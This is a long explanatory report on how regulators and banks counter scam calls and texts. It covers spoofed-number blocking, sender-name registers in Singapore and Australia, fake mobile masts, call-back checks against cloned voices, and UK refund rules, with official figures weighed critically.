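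Phone companies also block calls that show a number on a "Do Not Originate" list. Banks and public bodies use these numbers, such as those printed on bank cards, only to receive calls. This is the easiest kind of blocking to justify, because no legitimate call can show such a number.

BT said it stopped up to a million calls a day in its first month of blocking foreign calls that showed British landline numbers, and later reported very few complaints about calls blocked by mistake. TalkTalk, another phone company, reported that calls to its contact centres fell by about 60% after it started blocking. These early figures are the companies' own and don't measure fraud, but they suggest that the rule stopped many unwanted calls and few legitimate ones.

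### Displacement to mobile numbers

Ofcom had exempted mobile numbers from the blocking rule to protect travellers. In 2023, BT told Ofcom that it was blocking fewer calls with spoofed landline numbers than before and strongly suspected that some scammers had switched to British mobile numbers.

Ofcom demanded figures from the mobile networks after BT and others complained that data on the problem was thin. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) reports that about six times as many calls arrived from abroad with British mobile numbers as were known to be genuine roaming calls. The ratio ranged from four to thirteen across the networks. Some of the other five-sixths come from legitimate internet phone services that use mobile numbers, and Ofcom can't separate those from the spoofed ones. It still thinks scammers make tens or even hundreds of millions of these spoofed calls a year.

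From 15 July 2027, British phone companies should hide these numbers unless the call arrives by a route that verifies them, much as in France. Which?, a consumer group, asked why Ofcom wouldn't block the calls instead, and noted that Ofcom hadn't estimated the cost. Ofcom accepted that blocking could be effective. But some British travellers still depend on older 2G and 3G networks abroad, and companies can't reliably distinguish their calls from spoofed ones.

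Gateways could instead check whether the number's owner is abroad. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia have introduced real-time checks with the mobile operator. Ofcom decided that this would cost too much, could delay calls and might create a privacy risk if it involved a central list of everyone travelling. The benefit would also shrink as 4G and 5G roaming spreads, because those calls pass through the customer's home network, which checks the number.

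Hiding the number may have only a modest effect on whether people pick up. In an Ofcom survey in February 2026, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar British mobile number, and 17% said the same of a withheld number. If people behave as they say, scammers would lose a little under a third of their answered calls. Ofcom also expects people who do answer to be more careful, which is plausible but hard to test in a survey.

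The Communications Council UK, a trade body, warned that people might put too much trust in the mobile numbers they can still see. Ofcom accepts some risk of this, since a scammer with a real British SIM card can still show a valid number.

### Choosing between the three approaches

| Country | Domestic call without a signature | Call from abroad showing a domestic number |
|---|---|---|
| United States (proposed) | Block it if it arrives over IP | Sign it with a C at the gateway and pass it on |
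| France | Cut it off | Cut it off if unauthenticated, but only hide the number if it is a mobile |
| United Kingdom | Deliver it, since calls carry no signatures | Block most landline numbers, and hide unverified mobile numbers from July 2027 |

France and the UK will soon treat mobile numbers from abroad in almost the same way, although only France signs calls. Signing has therefore given France little advantage on this problem so far, and most further improvement in both countries will come from better roaming technology. Signing is more useful for tracing a call back to the company that started it, and against spoofing that starts inside a country, which a check at the border cannot detect.

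The choice should therefore depend partly on where the bad calls come from. TalkTalk told Ofcom that the vast majority of the known scam calls it investigated had reached it from international carriers, so blocking at the border was a sensible first step for the UK. Few American tracebacks now lead abroad. Some of the companies involved may be American only in name, but a border check would still miss their calls. American regulators have more to gain from signing, but only if they also vet the companies that sign the calls.

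## Registering who may send business texts

Phone companies assign numbers, so a company that signs a call has records to check. But businesses typed in the sender names at the top of their texts themselves, without anyone assigning them. Regulators had to create a list of who was entitled to use each name before anyone could check a text against it.

### How a false text joins a real thread

When a nurse texts a patient from an ordinary mobile, the phone network fills in the nurse's number from its own records. The clinic's automated reminders instead come from software, which sends each text to an aggregator, a company that passes business texts in bulk to the phone networks. The software also supplies the sender's name, which can be up to 11 characters long, such as "HarbourClin".

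The text may go through several aggregators, and the patient's network can see which one delivered it. But without a register, the network can't tell whether the clinic or a scammer with an account at another aggregator filled in the name.

The patient's phone groups messages by the same field, so the fake appears among the clinic's genuine reminders, just as the false OCBC texts appeared among the bank's. ACMA's *About the register* shows the same thing happening with a false "AusPost" text.

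### Short codes, registered numbers and registered names

One remedy is to use a short code instead of a name. This is a five- or six-digit number reserved for business texts. In the United States, the clinic would lease one from a central registry run for the mobile industry. It would then tell the phone companies what its texts are for and how patients can opt in and out. A phone company that approves the plan accepts texts sent from the code through the clinic's chosen provider. A text that shows the code but comes by another route should not get through.

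American businesses can also text from an ordinary number under an industry system called 10DLC ("ten-digit long code"). The clinic's messaging provider sends two entries to a shared database, The Campaign Registry. The "brand" entry gives the clinic's legal name and tax number, which the registry compares with business records. The "campaign" entry describes the purpose of the texts and includes samples. After approval, the provider links the clinic's number to the campaign, and the networks check for that link when a text arrives. At first, phone companies charged more for unregistered business texts and filtered them more heavily. Since 2023, messaging providers have blocked them.

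Neither system shows the patient who is texting, because American networks generally don't carry sender names. The patient sees only a number, so a scammer has no trusted name to copy, but a number registered to a front company looks as legitimate as the clinic's. The main benefit of 10DLC is that phone companies can trace a number to a registered business and cut it off.

Singapore and Australia kept the names and built national registers of who may use them.

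| | Leased short code (US) | Registered ordinary number (10DLC) | Register of sender names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The business leases a code and submits its message plan | The messaging provider submits the business and its campaign | The business applies to the registry (Singapore) or through its phone or messaging company (Australia) |
| Vetting | Phone companies review the plan | The registry checks the legal name and tax number; reviewers check the campaign | The business needs an official business number and a claim to the name |
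| Check in transit | The text must come by the approved route | The number must belong to an approved campaign | The name must match the register |
| Unregistered senders | Networks don't carry the text | Messaging providers block the text | Networks deliver the text under a warning label |

The categories overlap because SGNIC, which runs Singapore's registry, also accepts five-digit short codes beginning with 7 and some longer numbers used by businesses. The applicant must prove that a Singapore mobile operator issued the number and that no other organisation uses it. Numbers that belong to a SIM card are not eligible.

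### From a voluntary to a compulsory register

Priezkalns writes in *Singapore to Flag All A2P SMS from Unregistered Senders as ‘Likely Scam’* that Singapore adapted an approach first tried in the UK by the Mobile Ecosystem Forum, an industry body. A pilot began in August 2021, four months before the OCBC texts, and the registry opened in March 2022. Joining was voluntary, and networks blocked only texts that copied a registered name.

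By 30 March 2022, 25 organisations had joined, including banks and government agencies, according to the communications ministry (MCI, 2022). In August, IMDA (2022) acknowledged that scammers could still use the name of an organisation that had chosen not to register, or a name that belonged to nobody. More voluntary registration would have reduced the misuse of real organisations' names, but only a rule for unregistered names deals with invented ones, because a scammer can always make up a plausible parcel company.

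IMDA announced such a rule in October 2022, when 198 merchants had signed up in seven months of voluntary registration. By January 2023, just before the label took effect, more than 1,200 organisations had registered over 2,600 names, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). The prospect of a warning label had therefore brought in about a thousand more within three months. The total was close to 4,000 merchants by December 2023. A bank that scammers already copy has its own reason to join, but a clinic has little reason until its reminders are about to be labelled "Likely-SCAM".

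### What a sender has to do in Singapore

SGNIC describes the process in enough detail to follow the clinic through it:

1. The clinic opens an account with its Singapore business number and names the licensed aggregators that will carry its texts.
2. It applies for "HarbourClin". SGNIC rejects generic names, and asks for evidence such as a website or brochure if the name isn't unique to the applicant's brand. Otherwise, the first applicant gets the name.
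3. After the clinic has paid, SGNIC sends the approved name to the aggregators in a weekly update.
4. The aggregators check that each text using the name comes from the clinic's account or from a representative with a signed letter of authorisation.

The whole process typically takes about 19 days. The sender name must match the registered one exactly, including capitalization, so "HARBOURCLIN" would need its own registration. The clinic must also send its texts through licensed aggregators, because networks block texts that use a registered name but arrive through any other aggregator, even if the name's owner sent them.

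An organisation can also register names that it never intends to use. A bank called XYZ might put "XYZ Info" and "XYZ Service" on a list of names that nobody may send from. Texts from those names would then be blocked instead of reaching customers under the "Likely-SCAM" heading.

Registrations last a year. If the owner doesn't pay for renewal in time, the system automatically removes the name and the owner has to apply again, first come, first served. Losing a name that customers trust is a security risk because someone else could register it first, so somebody in the organisation should be responsible for renewing it on time.

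### Whether Singapore ever blocked unregistered names

IMDA originally planned to replace its temporary label with a block. The trade publication Mobile World Live and Priezkalns both reported that networks would block all texts sent under unregistered names after about six months, which would have meant 1 August 2023.

The general block on unregistered names appears never to have started. On 31 July 2023, IMDA confirmed that the labelling would continue, according to an update in *How to Securely Terminate SMS in Singapore* (2023), a guide from iBASIS, which carries international texts. SGNIC's instructions to senders still describe the label. Singapore's results are therefore evidence about labelling unregistered names and blocking copies of registered ones, but not about blocking every unregistered name.

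Texts from unregistered senders are probably labelled rather than blocked partly because some come from foreign businesses. Registration requires a business number, and a foreign company has to set up a local subsidiary or branch to get one. ScamShield's *Why am I still receiving SMS from "Likely-SCAM" Sender ID?*, a help page for the government's anti-scam app, explains that the app does not block these texts because they might include a one-time code from a foreign business. Blocking them would lock some people out of their accounts with overseas companies, while labelling them lets a person who has just asked for a code still find it.

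### What the 64% fall measures

IMDA's best-known evidence for the registry is a 64% fall in scams by SMS from the last quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2022. That period ended seven months before the "Likely-SCAM" label existed, so the figure doesn't measure the label's effect, and it's weak evidence even for the voluntary register.

The main problem with the 64% fall is that it is measured from the last quarter of 2021, which included the OCBC scam. IMDA didn't give the number of cases behind the percentage, but other official figures allow a rough estimate. Police counted 13,576 scam cases of all kinds in the first half of 2022, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). IMDA put the SMS share at about 8% in the second quarter. If half of the cases occurred in that quarter, about 540 came by SMS, and a 64% fall implies about 1,500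 in the last quarter of 2021.

The OCBC attack alone had 790 victims. If police recorded all of them in that quarter, they made up about half of the baseline, and the fall without them would be about 24%. If police recorded a fifth of them in January instead, the fall without the rest would be about 38%. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that much of the 64% fall came from comparing against a period that included an exceptional December.

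The registry may still have helped. It was set up to prevent another case like OCBC's, and its 25 early members included banks, whose names are the most valuable to scammers. But it opened only in March 2022, so for most of the period it was either not yet open or very small.

A later figure fits the timing of the label better. IMDA reported that SMS scam cases fell by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory on 31 January 2023. It didn't give the number of cases or the period it used for comparison. The networks had also been told to install filters that scan texts for scams and malicious links from the end of October 2022, so two large changes came about three months apart. The 70% fall is reasonable evidence that the two measures together worked, at least at first.

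### What later figures show

Later evidence is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the register's effect either. In April 2026, MDDI (2026), the successor to the communications ministry, told Parliament that scams beginning with an SMS fell by 65% between 2024 and 2025, while those beginning with a phone call fell by 19%. The ministry was answering a question about the misuse of local SIM cards, and credited new anti-scam measures and stronger enforcement without mentioning the register. The "Likely-SCAM" label was in force throughout both years, so its introduction can't explain the fall between them.

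The police publish figures for the most common ways that scammers first contact victims, and SMS is no longer among them. In the first half of 2025, the fifth most common method accounted for 992 of 19,665 cases, according to ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). SMS must have ranked lower, so its share was at most about 5%, compared with 8% in the second quarter of 2022.

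The first half of 2026 looks better still:

| First contact | Cases, January to June 2026 | Share of all scam cases |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging platforms, such as WhatsApp | 4,636 | 27.6% |
| Social media | 4,488 | 26.7% |
| Online shopping platforms | 1,890 | 11.2% |
| Phone calls | 1,631 | 9.7% |

The police also attribute 89.0% of cases to online platforms. If SMS doesn't count as an online platform, then SMS and all other offline methods except phone calls account for 1.3% of cases, or about 220. The police don't spell out their definitions, so the 5% limit for 2025 is the safer figure.

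SMS has become a minor route for scams in Singapore, and the register is probably part of the reason. But scammers did very well through other routes while Singapore was securing its sender names. The total number of scam cases nearly doubled between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, then fell over the next two years.

### Australia's "Unverified" thread

Australia began with a voluntary pilot that protected the names of organisations scammers often impersonated. Registration for the compulsory scheme opened on 30 November 2025. By the end of March 2026, 2,761 organisations had registered 3,648 names, and 123 phone and messaging companies had approval to take part (ACMA, 2026). The total had passed 17,000 names by June, so most senders seem to have waited until the deadline was close, as in Singapore.

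A business can justify its sender name with a business name, company name, trade mark or domain name, according to JD Supra's *Australia*, a legal briefing. Its contact email in the official business register must also be current. This presumably makes it harder for a stranger to register a name on the business's behalf, because the government already holds the address.

The "Unverified" label, in force since 1 July 2026, replaces the sender's name. If the clinic hasn't registered, its reminder appears without "HarbourClin" and may sit in the shared thread alongside parcel and tax refund scams. The patient has to work out from the text itself who sent it. A scammer loses more, because the scam relied mainly on the copied name to seem genuine.

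ACMA says unregistered names are labelled "while the register grows", and it has set no cut-off date for registration. Singapore's temporary label is now almost four years old, which suggests that such an arrangement can last.

The results available so far predate the label and serve mainly as a baseline. Phone companies reported blocking more than 45.2 million scam texts between January and March 2026. Complaints to ACMA about scam texts had already dropped from 334 in the 2023–24 financial year to 87 in 2024–25, and stood at 64 after three quarters of 2025–26. The compulsory scheme did not cause that earlier fall, so any later comparison of complaints before and after the register should take it into account. The pilot also complicates the comparison. Many of the names that scammers have most reason to copy already had some protection before July 2026, so the launch may have changed less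 for banks than for businesses outside the pilot.

A better test would track texts that copy business names separately from other scam texts. If the label works, the texts that copy names should decline faster than the rest. Blocked-message totals can't show this, because they rise both when scammers send more texts and when filters improve.

### Ordinary numbers and messaging apps

Australia's register, like Singapore's, doesn't cover ordinary mobile numbers, according to *SMS Regulations Australia*, a guide from the messaging vendor Smstools. A scammer can still text from one and claim to be a bank. The text won't appear under the bank's name or in its existing thread, which is a real handicap for the scammer, but it will arrive without a warning.

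Singapore limits access to ordinary numbers. Since February 2026, one person can register no more than ten SIM cards on monthly contracts across all networks, and police disrupted more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of the year. Customers can also ask their network to block all texts from abroad. More than 250,000 subscribers have done so, according to MDDI (2026), compared with over 1.3 million who block calls from abroad. Both options suit people who expect no calls or texts from abroad, but blocking texts also stops foreign login codes.

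Messaging apps are harder for a telecoms regulator to control, because their messages travel over the internet and are not checked against the register. Apple's and Google's apps show internet messages alongside SMS, so recipients may not notice whether a message was checked.

In Singapore, protecting the government's sender name for texts has not stopped scammers from impersonating officials through other channels. Since July 2024, all agencies have sent texts under the single name "gov.sg", which gives the public one name to remember instead of dozens. MDDI reports that agencies have sent 391 million texts under it, that 84% of the public recognise it, and that no scam text has come from it. Police still recorded 1,363 cases of scammers impersonating government officials in the first half of 2026, down 23% from a year earlier, and the scammers mostly used phone calls and WhatsApp.

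Some scammers tried to copy the name on services the register did not cover. *Singapore Tells Apple and Google to Block Fake Messages* (Truță, 2025) explains that the register protected "gov.sg" in SMS but not in iMessage or Google Messages. In November 2025, the authorities ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts and group chats from using names that mimic "gov.sg" or a government body, or else to filter out their messages (Nguyen, 2025, *Singapore wants Apple, Google to block government impersonation scam messages on devices*). Codes of practice issued in August 2026 added wider anti-scam duties for both services.

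The orders protect government names, but the iMessage scams that police described in 2026 didn't use them. The senders posed as courier companies, using overseas numbers or email addresses made of random characters, and sent victims to copies of couriers' websites. A rule against copied names would not catch a random address, so the recipient has to notice it, or a filter has to flag it based on the message and the sender's behaviour.

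Police think that scammers have been moving from phone lines to online platforms, citing their own disruption figures. In the first half of 2026, they disrupted 19% fewer mobile lines than a year earlier, but 13% more WhatsApp lines and 72% more scam websites. These figures partly reflect where the police looked and how good their tools had become. Reported cases that began on messaging platforms fell by 2% over the same period. There has been a shift in that SMS scams have fallen much faster than scams on messaging platforms, but the 2026 figures don't show that scammers moved the same volume from one to the other.

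### Fake mobile masts

Every check described so far works only on texts that pass through a phone company. Some scammers avoid these checks with a portable transmitter, often called an SMS blaster, that imitates a mobile mast and sends texts directly to nearby phones under any name the scammer chooses. These texts bypass aggregators and network filters, so a fake "HarbourClin" message can appear in the clinic's real thread even in a country with a strict register.

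The underlying weakness is in 2G, an old mobile standard that, unlike newer ones, doesn't require a network to prove its identity to the phone. Many phones still accept 2G connections so that they work in places without newer networks.

Police in several countries have caught people using these devices. In November 2024, Thai police arrested a man who had been driving one around Bangkok in a van, and said it had sent close to a million texts in three days. In June 2025, a London court jailed a man for more than a year for sending scam texts from a device in his car. The method's main limitation is that the transmitter reaches only nearby phones, so somebody has to carry it through a city and risk arrest, whereas a scammer with an aggregator account can work from another continent.

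Fake masts also make scam texts hard for a regulator to measure. The texts leave no trace in the phone companies' message records, so a claim that no scam text has used a protected name is only as reliable as recipients' reports. Phone companies can look for unusual patterns in how handsets lose their connection, and investigators can search for the radio signal. Users of many Android phones can block these texts by turning off 2G in the settings, but they then lose coverage in places that still depend on it.

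## Confirming a bank call or payment request through a second channel

A text from a fake phone mast can appear in a bank's real message thread, and a scammer with a cloned voice can call from a number that passes every check. The recipient can still catch both by calling back through an independent number or app. Here people rather than networks apply the default distrust, and no incoming call or message is enough to authorise a payment or release a security code, however familiar the voice.

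A call-back works against cloned voices because the recipient doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real, a judgment people often get wrong. A scammer who can imitate a clinic's director on an incoming call usually can't answer calls to the director's phone.

### Calling the bank back

For a bank customer, the procedure has three steps:

1. End the call, or leave the message unanswered.
2. Open the bank's app, or find the number on the back of the card.
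3. Contact the bank that way and ask whether it was trying to get in touch.

The second step matters most, because some scammers now ask customers to call them. CommBank's *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026), a guide from Australia's largest bank, describes texts and emails that contain no link and ask the customer to ring a number about a problem. Customers who call hear hold music and a menu, as they would at a real call centre. The person who answers may then recite the first six digits of the customer's card as proof that they work for the bank, but many cards share those digits.

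In March 2024, a caller posing as staff from the app-based bank Monzo told a British customer that his accounts were at risk and asked him to contact one of two mobile numbers. He approved a series of payments, some funded by a £10,000 loan in his name. In *DRN-5824812*, the Financial Ombudsman Service's ruling on his dispute with Monzo, the ombudsman thought the mobile numbers were among several signs that should have made him more careful, and awarded him only half of his later losses, £1,906 plus interest.

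Families can use the same procedure when a relative seems to be asking for money. *The next scam won’t look like a scam* (2026), from the Australian bank Westpac, recommends checking through another channel and agreeing on a code word. The code word is useful when the caller claims to have lost their phone, because calling the relative's usual number may then seem pointless. It only works if the family keeps it secret and remembers it in a crisis.

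### Checking a business payment

Businesses have more to check, because the person requesting a payment may be an impostor, or a genuine manager may be passing on false bank details. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud* advises companies to confirm urgent requests through a contact method they already know, and to make sure nobody can request, approve and carry out a transfer alone.

Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples owes $48,000 to Tidewell Imaging, a fictional scanner supplier. The bookkeeper gets a call in the director's voice. The caller says Tidewell has changed banks and will cancel a delivery unless the clinic pays today. During the call, an invoice with the new account number arrives by email.

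The clinic requires a call-back for any new or changed bank account, and for any payment that someone describes as urgent or secret. The bookkeeper follows the same steps whether or not the request seems genuine:

| Step | If a scammer has cloned the director's voice | If the director really called |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End the call and write down the request | No money moves | No money moves |
| 2. Compare the account number with the one on file | It differs, so the payment goes on hold | It differs, so the payment goes on hold |
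| 3. Ring the director on the number in the staff directory | The director knows nothing about it, and the clinic refuses the payment | The director confirms the request |
| 4. Ring Tidewell on the number in the signed contract | Not needed | Tidewell confirms or denies the new account |
| 5. A second approver reads the record of both calls | Not needed | The approver releases the payment if both calls confirmed it |

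Step 3 stops the cloned voice, and step 4 catches fraud in which a scammer has deceived the director too. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, explains that criminals who redirect invoices often intercept emails or take over an email account. A false invoice sent from Tidewell's real mailbox would pass DMARC, and a scammer might answer any reply to it. The bookkeeper therefore has to call the phone number in the contract, not the one on the invoice.

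U.S. Bank also accepts a company email as a way to confirm an executive's request, but this is weaker than a phone call. UK Finance reports that criminals who impersonate chief executives may do so by getting into the company's email system, and a scammer with that access could also confirm the request.

The bookkeeper should ask Tidewell to read out its new account number, rather than reading the number to Tidewell and asking if it is correct. The bookkeeper should then record that number, the name of the person who confirmed it, the time, the phone number dialled and where they found that phone number. Without this record, the second approver has only the bookkeeper's word that the director called, so if a faked voice fooled the bookkeeper, the second approver would be approving the scam because of the same voice.

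This takes two phone calls when everyone is available. If the director is on a flight, a genuine payment will have to wait, and the clinic has to accept that in advance. If staff can skip the call-back when the director is hard to reach, a scammer only needs to call then.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, requesting a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video conference with people who looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Over about a week, he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post.

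Hong Kong police said the employee was the only real person in the meeting. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the scammers had used public video and audio of the people they impersonated.

The employee was suspicious at first, but felt reassured when he saw people on the video call who looked and sounded like his colleagues, according to Dezeen. A second channel is only useful if the recipient chooses it, and here the scammers had supplied both the message containing the request and the call that appeared to confirm it.

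The most useful control would have been a call to the finance chief before the first transfer, on a number from Arup's own directory. The fraud came to light when the employee finally asked headquarters, which is good evidence that such a call would have worked. Even a call after the first transfer would probably have saved most of the money, since the transfers averaged about HK$13 million each.

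A second approver would have helped only by checking the request independently, because one who joined the same meeting would have seen the same familiar faces. Watching for odd behaviour is even less reliable. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the fake participants mainly gave orders before the call ended abruptly. Today's software can hold a live conversation, so natural answers to questions don't show that a caller is genuine.

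The request for secrecy should also have its own rule, because an employee who believes a transaction is confidential has a reason not to call anyone to check it. A company can remove this reason by telling staff that secret payments also require a call-back, which no executive may waive.

In a second Hong Kong case, an employee sent HK$4 million after a video call with a fake finance chief. The South China Morning Post reported that she also discovered the fraud by checking, but only after she had paid.

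### Tools that identify the bank

Calling the bank back to check is hard for someone who has just heard that their savings are in danger. Several tools make this easier by giving the customer a reliable number or showing whether the call is really from the bank.

In the UK, customers of most banks can reach their bank by dialling 159 and naming it. *Stop, Hang Up, Call 159*, by Stop Scams UK, the industry group that runs the service, compares it to the national numbers for the police and the health service. Customers don't need to search for a number, so they are less likely to find a false one. The service isn't yet available from every phone company, and a call may cost the same as an ordinary national call.

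The 159 service received about 75,000 calls in its first six months, from September 2021, or roughly 400 a day (Mobile UK, 2022). Stop Scams UK's *Six new brands join 159* later reported more than 1,300 calls a day and over a million in total. By then the service connected callers to 27 banking brands, which held 99.2% of British current accounts.

These figures show that people use the number, but not how many scams it stops. At 1,300 calls a day, 159 would receive about 475,000 a year. UK Finance counted 6,016 cases in 2025 in which scammers posing as police or bank staff obtained a payment. Many of the calls must therefore be about genuine calls from banks, scams that had little chance of working, or other kinds of fraud. Some callers have already lost money and want to report it.

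Monzo's app has a feature called Call Status, which shows whether a Monzo employee is talking to the customer at that moment. Monzo could build it because its phone system and app share data in real time (Burner, 2024, *Battling Impersonation Scams*). If the phone is offline, the app shows that it can't check, and Monzo advises customers not to talk to anyone who claims to be from the bank until the phone is back online.

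Monzo states that its customers avoid 700 fraud attempts a month because of the feature. The Monzo engineer Burner quotes more cautiously describes about 700 monthly reports of suspected fraud. Some of those customers may have already decided the caller was a fraud and used the app only to report it, so the feature probably prevents fewer than 700 losses a month.

With Commonwealth Bank's version, CallerCheck, a member of staff instead triggers a message in the customer's app to confirm that the call is genuine. Customers used it 3.8 million times in the year to June 2024, according to CommBank (2024). The bank also said that customers' scam losses had halved from the year before, but it had introduced several other measures, so not all of the fall can be attributed to CallerCheck.

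A missing confirmation means different things at the two banks. Monzo says that it never calls without first arranging the call through its in-app chat, and its app tells the customer to hang up if no member of staff is on the line, so a false caller fails the check. CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?* says only that the bank "may" use the tool, so a call without a message is unverified but could still be genuine. A missing message would be much stronger evidence of fraud if CommBank promised to send one on every call.

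The banks also teach customers different habits. CommBank wants customers to respond to a message in its app during a call, while Monzo says it will never ask them to accept a notification on their phone. People with accounts at several banks can easily mix up such rules, whereas hanging up and calling back works with every bank.

### Payee names and payment delays

If the customer believes the caller, the bank can still intervene before the money leaves. One way is to compare the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account, a service called Confirmation of Payee in the UK. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, and they handled about 90% of transactions on the UK's two main bank transfer systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

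CommBank's equivalent, NameCheck, uses the bank's own records to estimate whether the name and account details match. CommBank estimates that NameCheck stopped more than A$40 million in scam payments and over A$370 million in mistaken payments in the year to June 2024. The mistaken payments were worth about nine times as much as the scam payments, which may help a bank justify the cost of the service.

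A matching name doesn't show that the payee is honest. If the clinic's false invoice gave an account in a stranger's name, the name check would probably produce a warning. It might not if the scammer had registered a company with a name close to Tidewell's and opened an account for it. Westpac warns that scammers are increasingly registering companies that look legitimate. DMARC has the same weakness, since a lookalike domain can pass it. The bookkeeper's call to the real Tidewell would expose the fraud.

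The bank can also hold a suspicious payment while its staff contact the customer. Frontier Economics found that British payment firms had put more effort into such interventions since 2023, often with specialist teams that try to break the scammer's influence over the customer. One firm introduced holds together with better monitoring, clearer name checks and other measures, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast. That figure depends on the accuracy of the forecast and doesn't separate the effect of the holds from that of the other measures.

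The case for delay is strong because money is hard to recover once it has been sent. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of claims eligible for refunds under the British rules, according to Frontier Economics. The firms appear to direct most of the extra checks at riskier payments, and the number of bank transfers has kept growing.

In the Monzo dispute, the ombudsman thought the bank should have stepped in at the fifth payment, of £850, because so many payments in one day were unusual for that customer. The customer would probably have told the bank the truth, since there was no sign that the scammers had given him a cover story. A delay is less useful when scammers have provided one, because the customer may then mislead the bank's staff, believing this protects the money.

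The tools in this table act at different points, so a bank can use them together:

| Tool | What the customer learns | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | The bank's own answer about the contact | More than 1,300 calls a day |
| Monzo Call Status | Whether Monzo staff are on the line now | About 700 reports of suspected fraud a month |
| CommBank CallerCheck | That a member of CommBank staff is on the line | 3.8 million uses in the year to June 2024 |
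| CommBank NameCheck | Whether the payee's name seems to fit the account | An estimated A$40 million in scam payments stopped in the year to June 2024 |

### How call-backs fail

A call-back can fail if the number belongs to a scammer. Scammers can put their own numbers on web pages, and a search engine or an AI assistant may then present one as the bank's. The bank's app and the number on a card or an old bill are safer. ACMA advises people who doubt a text to find verified contact details online or on a bill, and the bill is therefore the safer place to start.

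On some landlines, a call doesn't end immediately if only the person who answered hangs up. If the scammer stays connected, the victim may dial the bank's real number and reach the scammer again. Using a different phone avoids this.

A confirmation call can fail if a scammer controls the caller's phone or the number being called. CommBank warns that scammers may ask customers to install software that gives remote access to their computer. If the scammer has similar access to the customer's phone, the customer should ring the bank from another device, because the first phone is no longer an independent channel. A thief may also have taken over the number that the customer or bookkeeper is calling, for example by persuading a phone company to move it to a new SIM card. For large payments, the clinic could keep a second contact on file for each supplier, preferably a different person on a different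 number.

The most common problem may be that people never make a second call to check. Monzo's *Understanding impersonation scams* describes how scammers pressure victims to stay on the phone. If the customer looks at the app, according to Monzo, the caller may blame a technical fault or claim to belong to a specialist team that doesn't appear in Call Status.

The customer in the ombudsman case could almost certainly have used Call Status. Monzo was already quoting monthly averages for it three weeks after he lost his money. But at the time, customers had to look for it in the app's privacy and security section, and Monzo's engineer told Burner that the bank wanted to make it easier to find during a call. Monzo has since put it on the home screen.

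At work, the pressure may come from the victim's position. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6055880* concerns a young apprentice who had just started a job in March 2025 and was eager to impress. She believed a scammer's email that used a senior director's name. A new employee is unlikely to question a director unless the company has made clear that directors expect to be questioned.

### Whether people make the call

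Commonwealth Bank's research suggests that suspicion often isn't enough to protect people from scams. Martin's *Scam alert* reports that nearly one in three scam victims sensed danger but went ahead. CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026) reports that among victims who never spoke to anyone about the situation, 31% thought they could handle it themselves and 33% didn't think they needed to talk to anyone.

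These findings come from victims, so they leave out everyone who checked and avoided the scam. Talking to a friend is also different from calling the bank. The usage figures for 159 and the apps count people who checked, but not those who received a suspicious call and didn't check. Calculating a call-back rate would require counting both groups.

A business can measure how often its staff call back before acting on a request. U.S. Bank recommends drills in which staff receive a simulated suspicious call. The clinic would learn more about its protection by running such a drill every few months and recording the results than by reading its written policy. Some of the simulated requests should appear to come from senior managers, since those are the hardest to question.

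National fraud figures provide indirect evidence. UK Finance counted 29,406 cases of police and bank impersonation in 2021 and 6,016 in 2025, a fall of 80%. Losses fell by 60%, from £137.3 million to £55.5 million, so the average loss per case roughly doubled. UK Finance thinks the latest fall is probably due to public campaigns and to warnings that customers see when they make a payment.

That is plausible, and it is encouraging that the number fell while voice cloning was becoming cheaper. But phone companies were also blocking more spoofed calls, and banks were stopping more payments. Total losses from scams in which customers sent the money themselves hardly changed, at £583.2 million in 2021 and £576.4 million in 2025, because losses to investment and shopping scams grew. Some scammers may have switched from impersonating banks to these scams, but we can't tell from the totals whether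 the same people were involved.

### Who pays when nobody checks

A bank has more reason to build these tools if it has to pay when a customer is deceived. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom scammers trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the refund equally, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The sending firm can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who was careless, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rules exclude international transfers, card payments and cryptocurrency, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

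The biggest change was for firms that receive stolen money, which previously paid little or nothing towards refunds. They now have a reason to look for accounts that scammers control. The change for firms that send the money depended on their earlier policy. In 2023, firms in a voluntary refund scheme repaid 68% of their customers' losses, and most other firms repaid far less.

Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rules for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that the value of scams was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the first year than in 2023. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the rules cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the largest cut among the five with the lowest rates was 23%. This pattern suggests that liability made a difference, but unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, and every firm came under the rules at once,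 leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

UK Finance's figures show losses rising by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict this. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to report them, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 were probably for scams that began before the new rules.

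Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit from the reduction of £17 million to £29 million. Losses through international transfers, which the rules don't cover, grew by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rules caused all of that growth, and scams that take longer to be reported fell as much as the others, the net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefit was probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rules.

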